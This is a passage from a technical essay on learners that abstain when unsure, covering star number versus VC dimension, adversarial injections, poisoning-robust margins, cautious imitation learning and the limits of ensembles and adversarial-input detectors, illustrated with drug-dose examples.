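Thresholds have star number 2. If h₀ is the threshold at 50 and the doses are 40 and 60, a threshold of 35 relabels only 40, and a threshold of 65 relabels only 60. With three doses, at least two must lie on the same side of h₀. If these are 30 and 40, both harmless, then any threshold that labels 30 harmful also labels 40 harmful, so no threshold can relabel 30 alone. Likewise, if two doses are harmful, no threshold can relabel the higher one alone.

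A short argument connects this number to refusals. Take n ordinary inputs and suppose the predictor knows the labels of all but one. It refuses the remaining input only if some function fits all the others and differs from the true function there. The inputs for which this would happen can each be relabelled alone, starting from the true function, so there are at most s of them. The inputs are independent draws, so the last one to arrive is equally likely to be any of the n. The predictor therefore refuses it with probability at most s/n. Over T ordinary inputs, the average number of refusals is at most

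s (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ... + 1/T),

which is roughly s ln T. Injected inputs don't raise this limit, because true labels can only shrink the disagreement region.

With thresholds, the only doses at risk of refusal are the highest harmless one and the lowest harmful one. Goel and colleagues limit refusals to 2 log T, which is about 28 for a million ordinary doses, most of them early. *Refined Error Bounds for Several Learning Algorithms* shows that an unlucky draw of examples makes little difference. With probability at least 1 − δ, the share of ordinary inputs in the disagreement region after m examples is at most of order (s + ln(1/δ))/m.

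### Windows

If a drug is harmful only within some unknown window of doses, the star number is infinite. Let h₀ label every dose harmless. For each dose on any list, however long, some window contains that dose and none of the others. So if the drug is in fact harmless at every dose, the predictor will refuse to predict for every new dose, forever.

Goel and colleagues report this as a general rule. If the star number is finite, the share of ordinary inputs that an error-free predictor refuses shrinks toward zero, whatever the distribution of those inputs. If the star number is infinite, no such guarantee is possible.

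The star number describes the worst case over all distributions and all true functions, so a particular drug may require fewer refusals. Suppose a harmful window contains one in 10,000 ordinary doses. The predictor refuses about 10,000 doses before the first harmful one appears. After that, the window must include that dose, and only its extent in each direction is uncertain. At most four of any n doses are at risk: the outermost harmful dose and the nearest harmless dose at each end. By the same calculation as before, this adds at most about 58 refusals over a million doses. The narrower the window, the longer the wait for the first harmful result, so the predictor is least useful for the safest drugs.

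### Why the VC dimension does not settle the matter

Thresholds have VC dimension 1 and windows have VC dimension 2, so a learner that may make occasional errors needs only slightly more data for windows than for thresholds. An error-free predictor, however, refuses 28 times for thresholds and a million times for windows.

The VC dimension counts inputs that the class can label in every combination, whereas the star number requires only that the class can change one label at a time. Any set that meets the first requirement also meets the second, so the star number is never smaller than the VC dimension, but it can be arbitrarily larger. Hanneke and Yang use a class in which at most one of a given set of inputs is positive. For example, suppose at most one of 10,000 batches of a drug is contaminated. No function in the class labels two batches contaminated, so the VC dimension is 1. Any single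 batch could be contaminated, so the star number is 10,000. After 5,000 clean results, an error-free predictor still has to refuse the other 5,000 batches.

An ordinary learner commits to one candidate, such as "no batch is contaminated". If the truth is a different candidate, the learner is wrong only where the two differ, here on one batch. An error-free predictor must refuse wherever *any* candidate differs from the truth. Each difference may be tiny, but together the differences can cover every input the predictor has not yet seen.

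The gap can be large even when the star number is finite. Suppose a drug harms exactly those patients who have every risk factor on some unknown list. There are 20 possible factors, each patient has ten of them, and all 184,756 combinations are equally common. If the list contains more than ten factors, the drug harms none of these patients. But the examples can't rule out that the list consists of exactly the ten factors of a patient type not yet seen, so the predictor must refuse to answer for every new type. It therefore needs about 128,000 random examples before it can answer half of all requests. An ordinary learner needs far fewer. There are 2²⁰ possible lists, so by a standard calculation about 1,700 examples are enough to get its error rate below 1% with 95% confidence.

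| Assumption about the true function | VC dimension | Star number |
|---|---|---|
| Doses are harmful from some threshold upward | 1 | 2 |
| At most one of 10,000 batches is contaminated | 1 | 10,000 |
| Patients with every factor on a list are harmed | At most 20 | 184,756 |
| Doses are harmful within one window | 2 | Infinite |

A class of K functions has a star number of at most K − 1, because relabelling each input requires a different function. This helps explain why lessons make reliable learning easier. If a gate combines two of 100 earlier parts with "and" or "or", there are 9,900 possible gates, far fewer than the number of functions that a whole circuit could compute.

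### What a few errors buy

Amin Sayedi, Morteza Zadimoghaddam and Avrim Blum relaxed the "knows what it knows" model in 2010 to allow some mistakes. For windows, allowing even very few mistakes makes a big difference.

Goel and colleagues consider a drug with up to d separate harmful windows. Suppose d is 2 and ordinary doses almost never fall in the second window. Finding the first window no longer helps an error-free predictor, because the second could still be anywhere. The predictor can't even answer for a dose of 55 when 52 and 58 were both harmful, since 55 could fall in a harmless gap between the two windows.

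Their alternative is the strategy from the previous section, which answers only when the nearest earlier doses on both sides have the same label. With d windows, the label can change at most 2d times when the tested doses are listed in increasing order. Each error adds two changes, because it places a dose between two neighbours that both have the opposite label, so the strategy makes at most d errors.

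The refusals are also few. An ordinary dose is at risk only if the edge of a window lies between its neighbours among the ordinary doses, or if it is the lowest or highest dose so far. Each edge puts at most two doses at risk. Goel and colleagues put the total at 2d log T, but they count each window as a single threshold. Counting both of its edges gives a limit of about (4d + 2) ln T. With two windows and a million ordinary doses, the predictor makes at most two errors and refuses about 140 doses on average, whereas an error-free predictor might refuse all million.

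### When nobody knows what ordinary inputs look like

The nearest-neighbour strategy works only when the inputs lie along a line. The level-based algorithm from the previous section works for all classes of finite VC dimension, but the learner must know the distribution of ordinary inputs.

A learner that doesn't know the distribution can use the inputs it has already seen, although an adversary may have injected many of them. For classes of VC dimension 1, Goel and colleagues found a method that tracks a score, roughly the number of past inputs whose labels the other past inputs don't determine. Each new input raises the score by at most 1. When an input's label is uncertain, the learner answers only if an error would lower the score by at least some amount α. The score can't fall below zero, so the number of errors in T rounds is at most of order T/α. The number of wrongful refusals (refusals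 of ordinary inputs) is about α log T, so a larger α means fewer errors but more refusals. Setting α to √T balances the two. In a million rounds, the limits are then 2,000 errors and about 13,800 wrongful refusals, compared with a few dozen errors and wrongful refusals combined for a learner that knows the distribution.

*Reliable Abstention under Adversarial Injections* (Edelman and Goel, 2026) proved that much of this gap is unavoidable. For one class of VC dimension 1, an adversary can force any learner that doesn't know the distribution to make on the order of √T errors and wrongful refusals combined.

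Their construction resembles a search for the one faulty part in a machine built from 1,000 assemblies, each built from 1,000 smaller ones, and so on for many levels. An assembly fails its test exactly when it contains that part. This class has VC dimension 1 because no two assemblies can produce all four combinations of pass and fail. Two separate assemblies can't both fail, and an assembly can't pass if a smaller one inside it fails.

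The adversary divides a stream of a million tests into 1,000 blocks of 1,000. The first block consists of random picks from the machine's main assemblies, the second of random picks from the components of whichever main assembly is faulty, and so on down the levels. One block, chosen at random, contains ordinary inputs, and the adversary injects all the others. The stream looks the same to the learner whichever block is ordinary.

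Suppose an assembly arrives that the learner has not seen before, and the block's faulty assembly has not appeared earlier. A refusal counts against the learner with probability 1/1,000, the chance that this is the ordinary block. The answer "passes" is wrong with probability at least 1/1,000, since one of the block's 1,000 assemblies is faulty. Either choice therefore adds at least 1/1,000 to the expected number of mistakes and counted refusals. About 632 different assemblies appear in each block. Allowing for the blocks in which the faulty one turns up early, the average number of mistakes and counted refusals is at least 0.2 per block, or about 200 over the whole stream.

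A learner given the distribution would make at most one error here. It would identify the ordinary block, refuse every input in the other blocks without penalty, and answer "passes" in the ordinary block until the faulty assembly appeared. Even a single input known to be ordinary would be enough to identify that block.

Edelman and Goel give a learner for half-planes, where a straight line separates the two labels, for example on a plot of dose against body weight. Its combined total grows as T^(2/3), which is 10,000 for a million rounds, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. They point out that, without refusals, half-planes can't be learned robustly when an attacker adds correctly labelled examples. In that setting, the attacker can use many examples to cause an error on one chosen input. In a stream, this adds only one error to the learner's total, as long as the learner labels the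 added examples correctly or refuses them.

### The exchange rate between errors and refusals

A combined total doesn't show how many refusals a designer could avoid by accepting a few more errors. Yu and Blanchard prove a limit on this exchange. There is a class of VC dimension 1 such that, for any learner that doesn't know the distribution, any number of rounds T and any a between 0 and 1, some adversary forces on average

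at least T^a/32 errors, or at least T^(1−a)/2 wrongful refusals.

The adversary doesn't even need to adapt to the learner's answers. For a million rounds, the limits are as follows.

| a | Errors, at least | Or wrongful refusals, at least |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.03 | 500,000 |
| 1/4 | 0.99 | 15,811 |
| 1/2 | 31 | 500 |
| 3/4 | 988 | 16 |

The first row covers the predictor that makes no errors. Some adversary forces it to refuse at least half a million ordinary inputs on average. A learner that averages just under one error can still wrongly refuse almost 16,000, while one that averages 30 errors may wrongly refuse only about 500.

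For classes of VC dimension 1, these exponents are the best possible. The score-based method can reach any point on the scale, with at most 2T^a errors and T^(1−a) log T wrongful refusals. The numerical bounds are further apart. At a = 1/2 and T = 1,000,000, the method guarantees at most 2,000 errors and about 13,800 wrongful refusals, while the lower bound only rules out having both fewer than 31 errors and fewer than 500 wrongful refusals.

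For other classes of finite VC dimension, Yu and Blanchard offer an algorithm called AbstainBoost. It combines a huge number of simpler learners, each of which starts from a different guess about which rounds were ordinary:

1. Each simple learner treats the inputs from its guessed rounds as a sample of the ordinary distribution, estimates the shattering probabilities from them, and then runs a version of the level-based algorithm.
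2. AbstainBoost ignores any simple learner that has made too many errors. It also disregards a certain number of each learner's first answers, because a learner that has answered often with few errors is mostly right.
3. It takes a majority vote among the learners that still give an answer, and refuses if none do.

One of the guesses is correct, so at least one simple learner makes few errors and few wrongful refusals. The vote's performance is close enough to that learner's that, for any a up to 1/3, it makes at most about T^(3a) errors and d²T^(1−a) wrongful refusals, ignoring constants and logarithms. This guarantee requires an oblivious adversary, one that fixes its injections in advance.

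This proves that learning is possible without knowing the distribution, but AbstainBoost is far from usable in practice. It needs a separate learner for each possible choice of rounds, and there are about 10⁴⁴² ways to choose just 100 rounds out of a million. The guarantee also matters only for very long streams. With a = 1/4, which balances the two counts, and a VC dimension of 2, the limit on refusals exceeds the number of rounds until the stream reaches about a trillion rounds, even if the unstated constant is only 1.

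If a designer has a separate stock of inputs known to be ordinary, such as old hospital records that nobody could have tampered with, a single simple learner is enough. For a VC dimension of 2, Yu and Blanchard's bounds allow fewer than 139 errors and at most 18,000 wrongful refusals in a million rounds, but the proof requires a stock of more than a billion inputs. Edelman and Goel list as an open problem how many of these inputs the learner actually needs.

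Adaptive adversaries are harder to handle because they can see the ordinary inputs before choosing what to inject. The learner estimates how much doubt remains by checking the remaining candidates against its sample, but the adversary can choose injections that leave a set of candidates for which that sample gives a misleading estimate. Yu and Blanchard solve this problem for classes in which a limited number of examples can produce only a limited variety of candidate sets. These include linear classifiers in any number of dimensions, for which both counts grow no faster than about T^(3/4).

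For the remaining classes, they leave open whether every class of finite VC dimension allows a learner that, against an adaptive adversary, keeps both errors and wrongful refusals growing no faster than T raised to some fixed power below 1, such as T^0.99. They think it natural to expect that finite VC dimension is enough.

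## Whether the true function is among the candidates

Every proof of zero errors so far has assumed realizability. Without it, all the candidates can give the same wrong answer, as in the antibiotic example.

The geography questions provide another small example, because "largest" means biggest for a city but longest for a river. Suppose the designer uses the simple model class in which a word always contributes the same predicates, and the training data are:

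| Question | Output |
|---|---|
| city | city |
| river | river |
| largest city | biggest, city |

Only one mapping fits, and it translates "largest" as the predicate biggest. The predictor therefore outputs biggest and river for "largest river", when the correct output is longest and river. All three versions of the method make this error, including the row-space test, because "largest river" equals "largest city" minus "city" plus "river".

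The designer can't detect the problem from these data, because the mapping reproduces all three outputs exactly. If the training data also contained "largest river" with its correct output, no mapping would fit, and the designer would know from the empty candidate set that something was wrong with the class or the labels. Training data can refute realizability in this way, but finding a function that fits them all doesn't confirm it. On GeoQuery the predictor made no errors even though its assumptions were false, but nobody had picked the test questions to expose the exceptions.

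### What an adversary gains

When the true function is outside the class, the predictor answers wrongly on the inputs where all candidates make the same mistake. It doesn't refuse these inputs, because the candidates agree. If one ordinary question in 10,000 is of this kind, a test on 3,000 random questions has a 74% chance of including none of them, but an adversary who knows English can think of one, such as "largest river", and send it every day.

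An adversary who selects the training data can also do more harm when the true function is not among the candidates. Under realizability, no selection of correctly labelled examples can cause an error. In the geography case, the adversary can cause one by withholding "largest river", the example that would have revealed the problem.

Adding a true example can cause even more errors. Suppose a drug is harmful at doses of 50 and above, but the tablets with a dose of 20 are contaminated and harmful too. An adversary gives the learner two true results, harmless at 10 and harmful at 20. Every threshold above 10 and up to 20 fits these results, so the predictor labels every dose from 20 upward harmful, which is wrong for all doses between 20 and 50.

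### Enlarging the class

The designer can repair the geography example by letting each pair of adjacent words contribute its own predicates, as Khani and colleagues did on GeoQuery. Every question ends with a dummy word, so each word starts exactly one pair. A mapping on pairs can reproduce any mapping on words by ignoring the second word, so the new class contains the old one. It also contains the true function for these questions. The pair "largest river" does not occur in the training data, so the predictor now refuses.

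The repair reduces coverage, because a larger candidate set can only shrink the safe set. GeoQuery has 172 different words once types replace the place names, and these words can form nearly 30,000 pairs, although most never occur. If the linear-system predictor learns the right output after each refusal, it refuses at most 172 questions with the word class, but up to nearly 30,000 with the pair class.

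Pairs may not be enough either. In "largest American river", the word next to "largest" doesn't determine its meaning, so the designer would need triples. The designer could keep enlarging the class until it included all functions. It would then certainly contain the true function, but the predictor would answer only on inputs that were in the training data.

Blum and Saless (2024), in *Regularized Robustly Reliable Learners and Instance Targeted Attacks*, address this problem for guarantees that also cover corrupted training data. They note that such guarantees become vacuous for highly flexible classes, because the learner must abstain on any input where two functions that fit the data perfectly disagree. Their modified definition uses regularization, usually a preference for simpler functions, to allow nontrivial guarantees in this case.

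The doses tested, 10, 20, 30 and so on up to 90, were all harmless. If any function is possible, the predictor has to refuse to answer for a dose of 55, but if the function is simple enough that the label changes at most once as the dose increases, 55 must be harmless. A predictor could therefore answer "harmless, provided that the label changes at most once" and leave the user to judge whether that condition is plausible. The condition is still an assumption about the true function, but the predictor now states it with the answer that depends on it.

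### A budget for altered labels

Khani and colleagues deal with altered training labels by keeping every function that stays within a known limit of discrepancies. For semantic parsing, they replace the requirement SM = T with

‖SM − T‖₁ ≤ n.

The left-hand side sums the differences between the predicate counts a mapping predicts and the recorded counts. Adding or deleting one predicate in an output changes one count by 1, so replacing "city" with "river" takes two changes. If the adversary made at most n changes, the sum for the true mapping is at most n, so the true mapping stays in the set and a unanimous answer is still correct.

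Allowing for more alterations shrinks the safe set. In Khani and colleagues' experiment on artificial data, precision stayed at 100% as the number of alterations grew, but recall fell.

The budget works when contributions are whole numbers, but not with the faster linear program, which allows fractions. Suppose 100 training questions consist of just the word "Ohio", each with the output OH, and the budget is 1. With whole numbers, a mapping in which "Ohio" contributes OH twice is off by 100, so it is not a candidate. With fractions, "Ohio" can contribute 1.005 of OH, which is off by only 0.5 in total. Every contribution between 0.99 and 1.01 fits the budget, so the candidates no longer all give "Ohio" the same meaning. More examples narrow this range but never reduce it to a single value.

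The same thing happens with every word. If the budget is larger than the minimum the data permit, some mapping fits within it with room to spare, and that mapping can change slightly in any direction and remain a candidate. The candidates then disagree on every question, so the predictor refuses to answer any of them.

A predictor could keep the linear program by using the fact that true counts are whole numbers, although Khani and colleagues don't do this. In the example, the count lies between 0.99 and 1.01, so it must be 1. The predictor would compute the lowest and highest possible count of each predicate and answer whenever each range contains only one whole number. On GeoQuery this requires solving 114 linear programs per question, so the method loses much of its speed.

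They propose cleaning the training data instead. The designer sets aside each example in turn and runs the whole-number version, with its budget, on the rest. If the candidates disagree about the example, the designer removes it. The fast methods can then run on what remains. This description seems to omit a step. The candidates can agree on the input of an altered example, so the designer also has to replace that example's recorded output with the unanimous one.

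### Answers that carry their own margin

With a fixed budget, the designer must know how many labels the adversary can alter. If the adversary alters even one more than the budget allows, the predictor can give a wrong answer, but too large a budget makes it refuse needlessly. In *Robustly-reliable learners under poisoning attacks*, Balcan, Blum and colleagues (2022) avoid choosing a budget by giving each answer its own robustness level, which is a share of the training data. The answer is correct as long as the true function is in the class and the adversary has corrupted no more than that share. The adversary may replace the inputs of training examples as well as their labels, and may know in advance which request to attack.

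For problems with two labels, the level can be found by counting training errors. Let k be the smallest number of training examples misclassified by any function in the class that gives input x the opposite of the predicted label. If the opposite label were correct, the true function would disagree with at least k training examples, and the adversary must have corrupted all of them. The prediction therefore withstands up to k − 1 corruptions.

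Suppose doses of 10, 20, 30 and 40 tested harmless, and doses of 60, 70, 80 and 90 tested harmful.

| Request | Answer | Results that the opposite answer would contradict | Corrupted results the answer withstands |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Harmless | 10, 20, 30, 40 | 3 of 8 |
| 15 | Harmless | 20, 30, 40 | 2 of 8 |
| 25 | Harmless | 30, 40 | 1 of 8 |
| 35 | Harmless | 40 | 0 of 8 |
| 50 | Refuses | None | No guarantee |

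A predictor that follows the unanimity principle would treat the first four requests alike, but here a hospital that suspects one bad record can act on the answers for 5, 15 and 25 and ignore the one for 35.

No learner can guarantee a larger margin, because if k examples could be corrupted, the function that contradicts those k examples could be the true one. For the same reason, no error-free rule can answer more often than the unanimity principle allows. Balcan and colleagues also prove matching upper and lower bounds on the set of inputs that a learner can protect against every attack of a given size.

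These guarantees are stronger than certificates of stability, which show only that an adversary could not have changed the prediction. One such method splits the training data into parts, trains a classifier on each, and takes a majority vote. Each altered example affects only one classifier, so 19 alterations can't overturn a vote of 70 to 30. But the majority may be wrong even if no examples were altered. A program that labels every dose harmless is perfectly stable, because its predictions don't depend on its training data, even though it is wrong about every harmful dose.

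An adversary who can't make a confident answer wrong can still lower its margin. Suppose the adversary corrupts ten of 1,000 dose results. An answer is confident only if the opposite answer contradicts at least 11 of the results, because up to ten could be corrupt. The attack can remove ten contradictions, so the opposite answer must have contradicted at least 21 results beforehand. Doses with 20 or fewer results between them and the true threshold can therefore lose their confident answers. These are about 2% of ordinary doses on each side of the threshold, so corrupting 1% of the results can prevent confident answers to about 4% of ordinary requests.

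For windows the loss can be total. If every test was harmless, no answer for an untested dose has a margin at all.

Computing the margins can also be slow. A program that fits functions to data can find k if the designer adds many copies of x with the opposite label, but it must refit for each request. For linear separators, Balcan and colleagues give an efficient algorithm under conditions on the distribution of inputs.

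### When no function in the class is right

A noise budget and a margin both protect a true function that belongs to the class. If no function in the class is perfect, the best one may still have a low error rate η. Goldwasser and colleagues assume that some function in the class has an error rate of at most η on both the training and test distributions, and that the learner knows η. They prove that no learner can then guarantee that the error rate on test inputs and the refusal rate on ordinary inputs will both be below √(η/8).

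Because of the square root, a small imperfection has a large effect. A simple example shows where the square root comes from. Suppose ten rare groups of patients each make up 1% of ordinary patients. A drug is recorded as harmless for everybody in the training data, but it is actually harmful for one unknown group. The function that labels the drug harmful for exactly that group contradicts only 1% of the training data, so η is 1%. In use, all requests come from the ten groups in equal shares.

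If the predictor refuses all ten groups, it refuses 10% of ordinary patients. If it answers "harmless" for all of them, it is wrong on 10% of requests. If it refuses five groups, it refuses 5% of ordinary patients and is wrong on 5% of requests on average. The two rates always add up to 10%, which is √η. Collecting more records of the same kind doesn't help, because the new records for the harmed group will be wrong too.

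With a suitable setting, the Rejectron algorithm comes within a constant factor of the floor. In the limit of unlimited data, its guarantees are:

| Error rate of the best function | Floor | Errors on test inputs, at most | Refusals of ordinary inputs, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3.5% | 30% | 57% |
| 0.1% | 1.1% | 9.1% | 18% |
| 0.01% | 0.35% | 2.8% | 5.7% |

The constant matters a lot here. Even when the best function is right 99% of the time, which would satisfy many designers, the guarantee allows the learner to refuse more than half of ordinary inputs and get almost a third of test inputs wrong. If the test inputs came from the training distribution, an ordinary learner could answer everything with an error rate close to 1%. Goldwasser and colleagues conclude that their approach may be especially challenging where machine learning can't achieve a low error rate.

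Random noise is easier to handle than the wrong records in the patient example, because if each label is wrong with a probability below one half, the correct label eventually becomes the majority among repeated observations. Goldwasser and colleagues show that with such noise Rejectron keeps the kind of guarantee it has under realizability, but it needs many additional ordinary examples. With 10,000 examples for the main algorithm, a VC dimension of 10, noise of up to 10% and 95% confidence, their formula gives about 600 billion additional examples, ignoring constants and logarithms.

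### Matching the best function

Another response is to require only that every answer match that of f*, the function in the class with the lowest error rate on ordinary inputs. El-Yaniv and Wiener did this in 2011 when they extended their rule to the agnostic setting, in which the learner doesn't assume that any function in the class is perfect. A predictor that meets this requirement is called pointwise-competitive.

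A single contradictory example can no longer eliminate a function, because even f* may get that example wrong. The learner therefore keeps every function whose training error is close to the lowest, and answers only where all of them agree. A standard bound on the gap between training error and true error determines how close the training error must be. With a VC dimension of 1, a million random examples and 95% confidence, the gap is at most about 1.2 percentage points for every function in the class at once.

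Let g be the function with the lowest training error. The true error of f* is no higher than that of g. The training error of f* can exceed its true error by at most 1.2 points, and the true error of g can exceed its training error by at most the same amount. So f* stays in the set if the learner keeps every function whose training error is within 2.4 points of g's.

This caution makes the learner refuse more often. Suppose the functions are thresholds and 10% of labels are randomly wrong. Moving the threshold past 3% of ordinary doses raises its error rate by only 2.4 points, so after a million examples the learner still can't rule out thresholds that close to the true one, and it refuses about 6% of ordinary doses. Without noise, the chance of refusing the next ordinary dose would be at most two in a million.

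The guarantee also does not rule out errors that f* makes. In the antibiotic example, the best threshold may still mislabel a dose of 5 as harmless. A pointwise-competitive predictor may then do the same, and an adversary can send that dose as often as they like. In Balcan and colleagues' extension to the agnostic setting, an adversary can similarly cause a mistake, but only on an input that every low-error function in the class also gets wrong.

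### Noisy labels in a stream

The standard bound requires random examples, so it fails in a stream with injected inputs. Carolin Heinzler's thesis, *Adversarial Resilience against Clean-Label Attacks in Realizable and Noisy Settings*, solves this problem for thresholds. The adversary may inject any inputs, but each label is wrong with the same probability p, below one half, whether or not the input was injected. The learner knows the distribution of ordinary inputs.

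The algorithm refuses every dose in the current disagreement region and answers the rest. It updates the candidate set as follows:

1. Divide the disagreement region into three parts with equal probability under the distribution of ordinary doses.
2. Wait until M results have arrived in the middle part, where M = 16 ln T/(1 − 2p)² and T is the length of the stream.
3. Remove every threshold whose error rate on these M results exceeds the lowest by more than (1 − 2p)/2.
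4. Start again with the smaller disagreement region.

Dividing the disagreement region into thirds keeps the adversary from slowing the process with badly placed doses. Wherever the true threshold lies, at least half of the M results lie between it and one of the outer thirds. Thresholds in that outer third mislabel all of those results, except where noise changed the result, so with high probability they make too many errors to remain candidates. Each update therefore removes at least a third of the disagreement region, even if the adversary chose all M doses.

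Over the whole stream, the expected number of errors that the true threshold would not have made is at most 1. The limit on wrongful refusals grows with the square of log T. For a million rounds and 10% noise, it is about 28,000, compared with about 28 when all labels are correct. With 40% noise, it rises to about 230,000.

These results show that noise alone doesn't rule out near-perfect answers against an adversary, but they still depend on realizability. The true threshold gives the more probable label for every dose, so the class contains the function to be learned. An adversary who could choose which labels were wrong could make a false threshold look best. Heinzler notes that the proof relies heavily on the linear order of doses, so classes with a higher VC dimension would need a different approach.

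### Keeping every model with enough weight

Using a Bayesian learner is another way to keep the truth among the candidates when outcomes are random. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Neel Nanda, 2021) proposes one that imitates a demonstrator, such as a human expert, and may ask the demonstrator to act in its place. Each candidate is a model of the demonstrator that assigns a probability to every action in every situation.

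The learner starts with a prior weight for each model. Whenever the demonstrator acts, the learner multiplies each model's weight by the probability that the model gave to the action, then rescales the weights to add up to 1. It keeps the models with enough weight and takes each action with the lowest probability that any of them assigns to it. It asks the demonstrator with the remaining probability.

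Suppose two models of a pharmacist remain. One assigns a 90% probability to the pharmacist dispensing a drug and 10% to calling the doctor, while the other assigns 60% and 40%. The learner takes each action with the lower of its two probabilities, so it dispenses 60% of the time and calls the doctor 10% of the time. It asks the pharmacist the remaining 30% of the time. If the true model is among those kept, the learner never takes an action on its own more often than the pharmacist would, so it never dispenses a drug that the pharmacist would never dispense.

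In a simplified version, the learner keeps every model whose weight is above a threshold α. The true model's weight could fall below α if the demonstrator happens to act in ways that other models predict better. To bound this risk, let w be the true model's prior weight, and let R be the probability that the whole mixture of models gave to the observed actions, divided by the probability that the true model gave to them. The true model's current weight is then w/R.

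R starts at 1. At each step, its expected value doesn't increase, because averaging the ratio over the true probabilities leaves only the mixture's probabilities, which add up to at most 1. A quantity that is never negative, starts at 1 and doesn't rise on average has a chance of at most 1/c of ever reaching c. The true model's weight falls to α only if R reaches w/α, so the chance of this ever happening is at most α/w. The truth therefore stays in the set forever with probability at least 1 − δ if

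α ≤ δw.

With a prior weight of 1 in 1,000 and a tolerated failure chance of 1%, α must be 1 in 100,000 or less. The argument requires only that the demonstrator's actions follow the true model, so an adversary may choose the situations, even in response to earlier actions.

Cohen, Hutter and Nanda prove that the learner asks less and less often. They also prove a bound on the probability, under the learner, of events that would be unlikely with the demonstrator in charge. This bound is looser than in the pharmacist example because asking adds to the risk. When the learner asks with probability q, it can make an action up to 1 + q times as likely as it would be under the demonstrator alone, and these factors can multiply over many steps.

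One objection is that w may be zero. If no model matches the demonstrator, the weight moves to the models that come closest, and where they agree on a wrong action, the learner takes it without asking. A possible reply is that the theory allows any countable class, including one with a model for every possible computer program. With that class, it is enough for some program to describe the demonstrator's behaviour.

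But a larger class again reduces coverage. A common choice of prior gives a program of b bits a weight of about 2⁻ᵇ, so α must be even smaller. In the simplest case, every model predicts a definite action, and the learner keeps every model that has a prior weight of at least α and has made no wrong prediction. At most 1/α models have that much weight, and each question eliminates at least one, so the learner asks fewer than 1/α questions. For a true program of only 50 bits, this limit is more than 10¹⁵. The real number may be far lower, since one reply can eliminate many models, but the proof doesn't guarantee it.

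No algorithm can calculate the exact weights over all programs, because some programs never finish and there is no general way to tell which. A working system would have to use a smaller class of programs, which might not include the demonstrator.

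## Whether agreement can be checked in neural networks and generative models

Khani and colleagues could check infinitely many word mappings by comparing two of them, because any average of two mappings that fit the data also fits it. Neural networks lack this property. Averaging the weights of two networks that fit the training data often produces a network that fits it badly. Listing all the networks that fit is also impossible, since a large network can have billions of weights.

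Even a perfect check for agreement would be of little use if the network is large enough to memorize its whole training set plus one more example with any label. The predictor would then have to refuse every new input, just as it must when the model class includes all functions. To get any answers, the designer must exclude networks that merely memorize and compare only those that training might realistically produce. Nobody has an exact description of this smaller set, so nobody can prove that it contains the true function.

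Freezing most of the network makes an exact check possible. Khosravani's method covers every final stage that fits the labelled images, but it keeps the earlier stages fixed. If those stages turn two images with different true labels into the same list of numbers, no final stage can label both correctly.

### A few trained networks in place of all candidates

The usual substitute is an ensemble. The designer trains several networks on the same data, each from different random starting weights, and the predictor answers only when they agree.

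The networks in an ensemble can all agree on an input even though training could have produced one that disagrees. If a share q of all the networks that training could produce would give a different answer, the chance that none of them is among n trained networks is (1 − q)ⁿ. With ten networks and q at 5%, this chance is 60%. If q is 1%, the designer needs 299 networks for a 95% chance of including at least one that disagrees. For word mappings, a single random draw was enough to detect disagreement.

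Some candidates will never appear in an ensemble, however large. In the window example, where every tested dose was harmless, networks trained on the results will probably all label every dose harmless, because nothing in the training leads them to place a harmful window between the tested doses. They would then agree that a dose of 55 is harmless, and they would all be wrong if the true window lies between 50 and 60.

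In *Herds of Dumb Models*, Mc Guire, Allende and Hernández tried to make the networks as different as possible. They generated small image classifiers with random architectures, trained each on a random 20% of the CIFAR-10 training set, and formed eight groups of 16 networks. Each group could return a label or "don't know", and the system accepted a label only if all eight groups gave it.

On 300 ordinary test images, the groups agreed on the right label for 134 and never agreed on a wrong one. With 134 error-free answers, the 95% upper limit on the error rate is still 2.2%. Mc Guire and colleagues then used 300 images from CIFAR-100, whose classes have different names, so that "don't know" was the intended reply. All eight groups agreed on a label for 15 of these images. The researchers inspected the 15 and counted only four as real errors, because some classes, such as trucks and vehicles,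 overlap in content.

The unanimous errors probably have a common cause, although the paper attributes them to chance agreement. Each group labelled between 38 and 47 of the 300 unfamiliar images, or about 14%. If the groups had done so independently, the expected number of images labelled by all eight would have been about 0.00005, so even four is far more than chance can explain. Some unfamiliar images look like a known class to almost any network trained on these photographs, whatever its architecture.

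### Selective ensembles

Black, Leino and Fredrikson (2021), in *Selective Ensembles for Consistent Predictions*, proved a different kind of guarantee for ensembles. They were concerned that retraining a model with a new random seed, or with one training example removed, can change its decision about a particular person. Their target is the *mode prediction*, the label that training would produce most often if repeated endlessly.

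The ensemble counts the votes for the two most popular labels and tests statistically whether the lead could be a coin-toss result. It returns the leading label if the test is significant at a chosen level α, and otherwise refuses to answer. For any given input, the probability that it returns a label other than the mode prediction is at most α.

With ten networks, two labels and α at 5%, at least nine networks have to agree. If 80% of all possible networks would give the same label, an ensemble of ten refuses to answer about 62% of the time. With 100 networks, a vote of 61 to 39 is enough. A larger ensemble can therefore answer when a larger share of its networks disagree, whereas the unanimity principle requires all of them to agree regardless of number.

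On seven standard datasets, ensembles of ten networks never contradicted each other when they answered, and they refused 1% to 5% of inputs in most cases. This helps a bank that doesn't want its credit decisions to depend on a random seed, but agreement doesn't show that the decisions are right. Black and colleagues point out that training may reliably produce a model that misclassifies certain inputs. In the window example, the mode prediction for a dose of 55 is "harmless", and a selective ensemble would return it with full confidence.

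The guarantee also assumes that nobody chose the input after seeing the ensemble. For each input, up to a fraction α of ensembles may confidently return the wrong mode. Every ensemble could therefore fail this way on some inputs, and an adversary who can run the networks can search for them. Khani and colleagues' check for bags of words doesn't have this weakness.

### Attackers who search

An attacker with a copy of each network can search directly for an input on which all of them give the same wrong answer. This is the same kind of search as for a single network, but harder.

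Programs that try to detect hostile inputs have a poor record against attackers of this sort. In 2017, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner defeated all ten of the proposed detectors they examined. A detector is one more function of the input, so an attacker who knows about it can look for an input that fools both the classifier and the detector. Good results on attacks that ignore the detector are therefore weak evidence that it will stop attacks designed to get past it.

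Some later detectors come with proofs, but for a narrower class of attacks. In *Provably Safeguarding a Classifier from OOD and Adversarial Samples*, Atienza, Labreuche and colleagues (2025) build a predictor that refuses an input if its internal representation is too far from those of the training examples with the predicted label. The internal representation is the list of numbers that a network computes before it picks a label. They set the distance threshold with extreme value theory, a branch of statistics that engineers use to estimate rare extremes such as the height of rogue waves.

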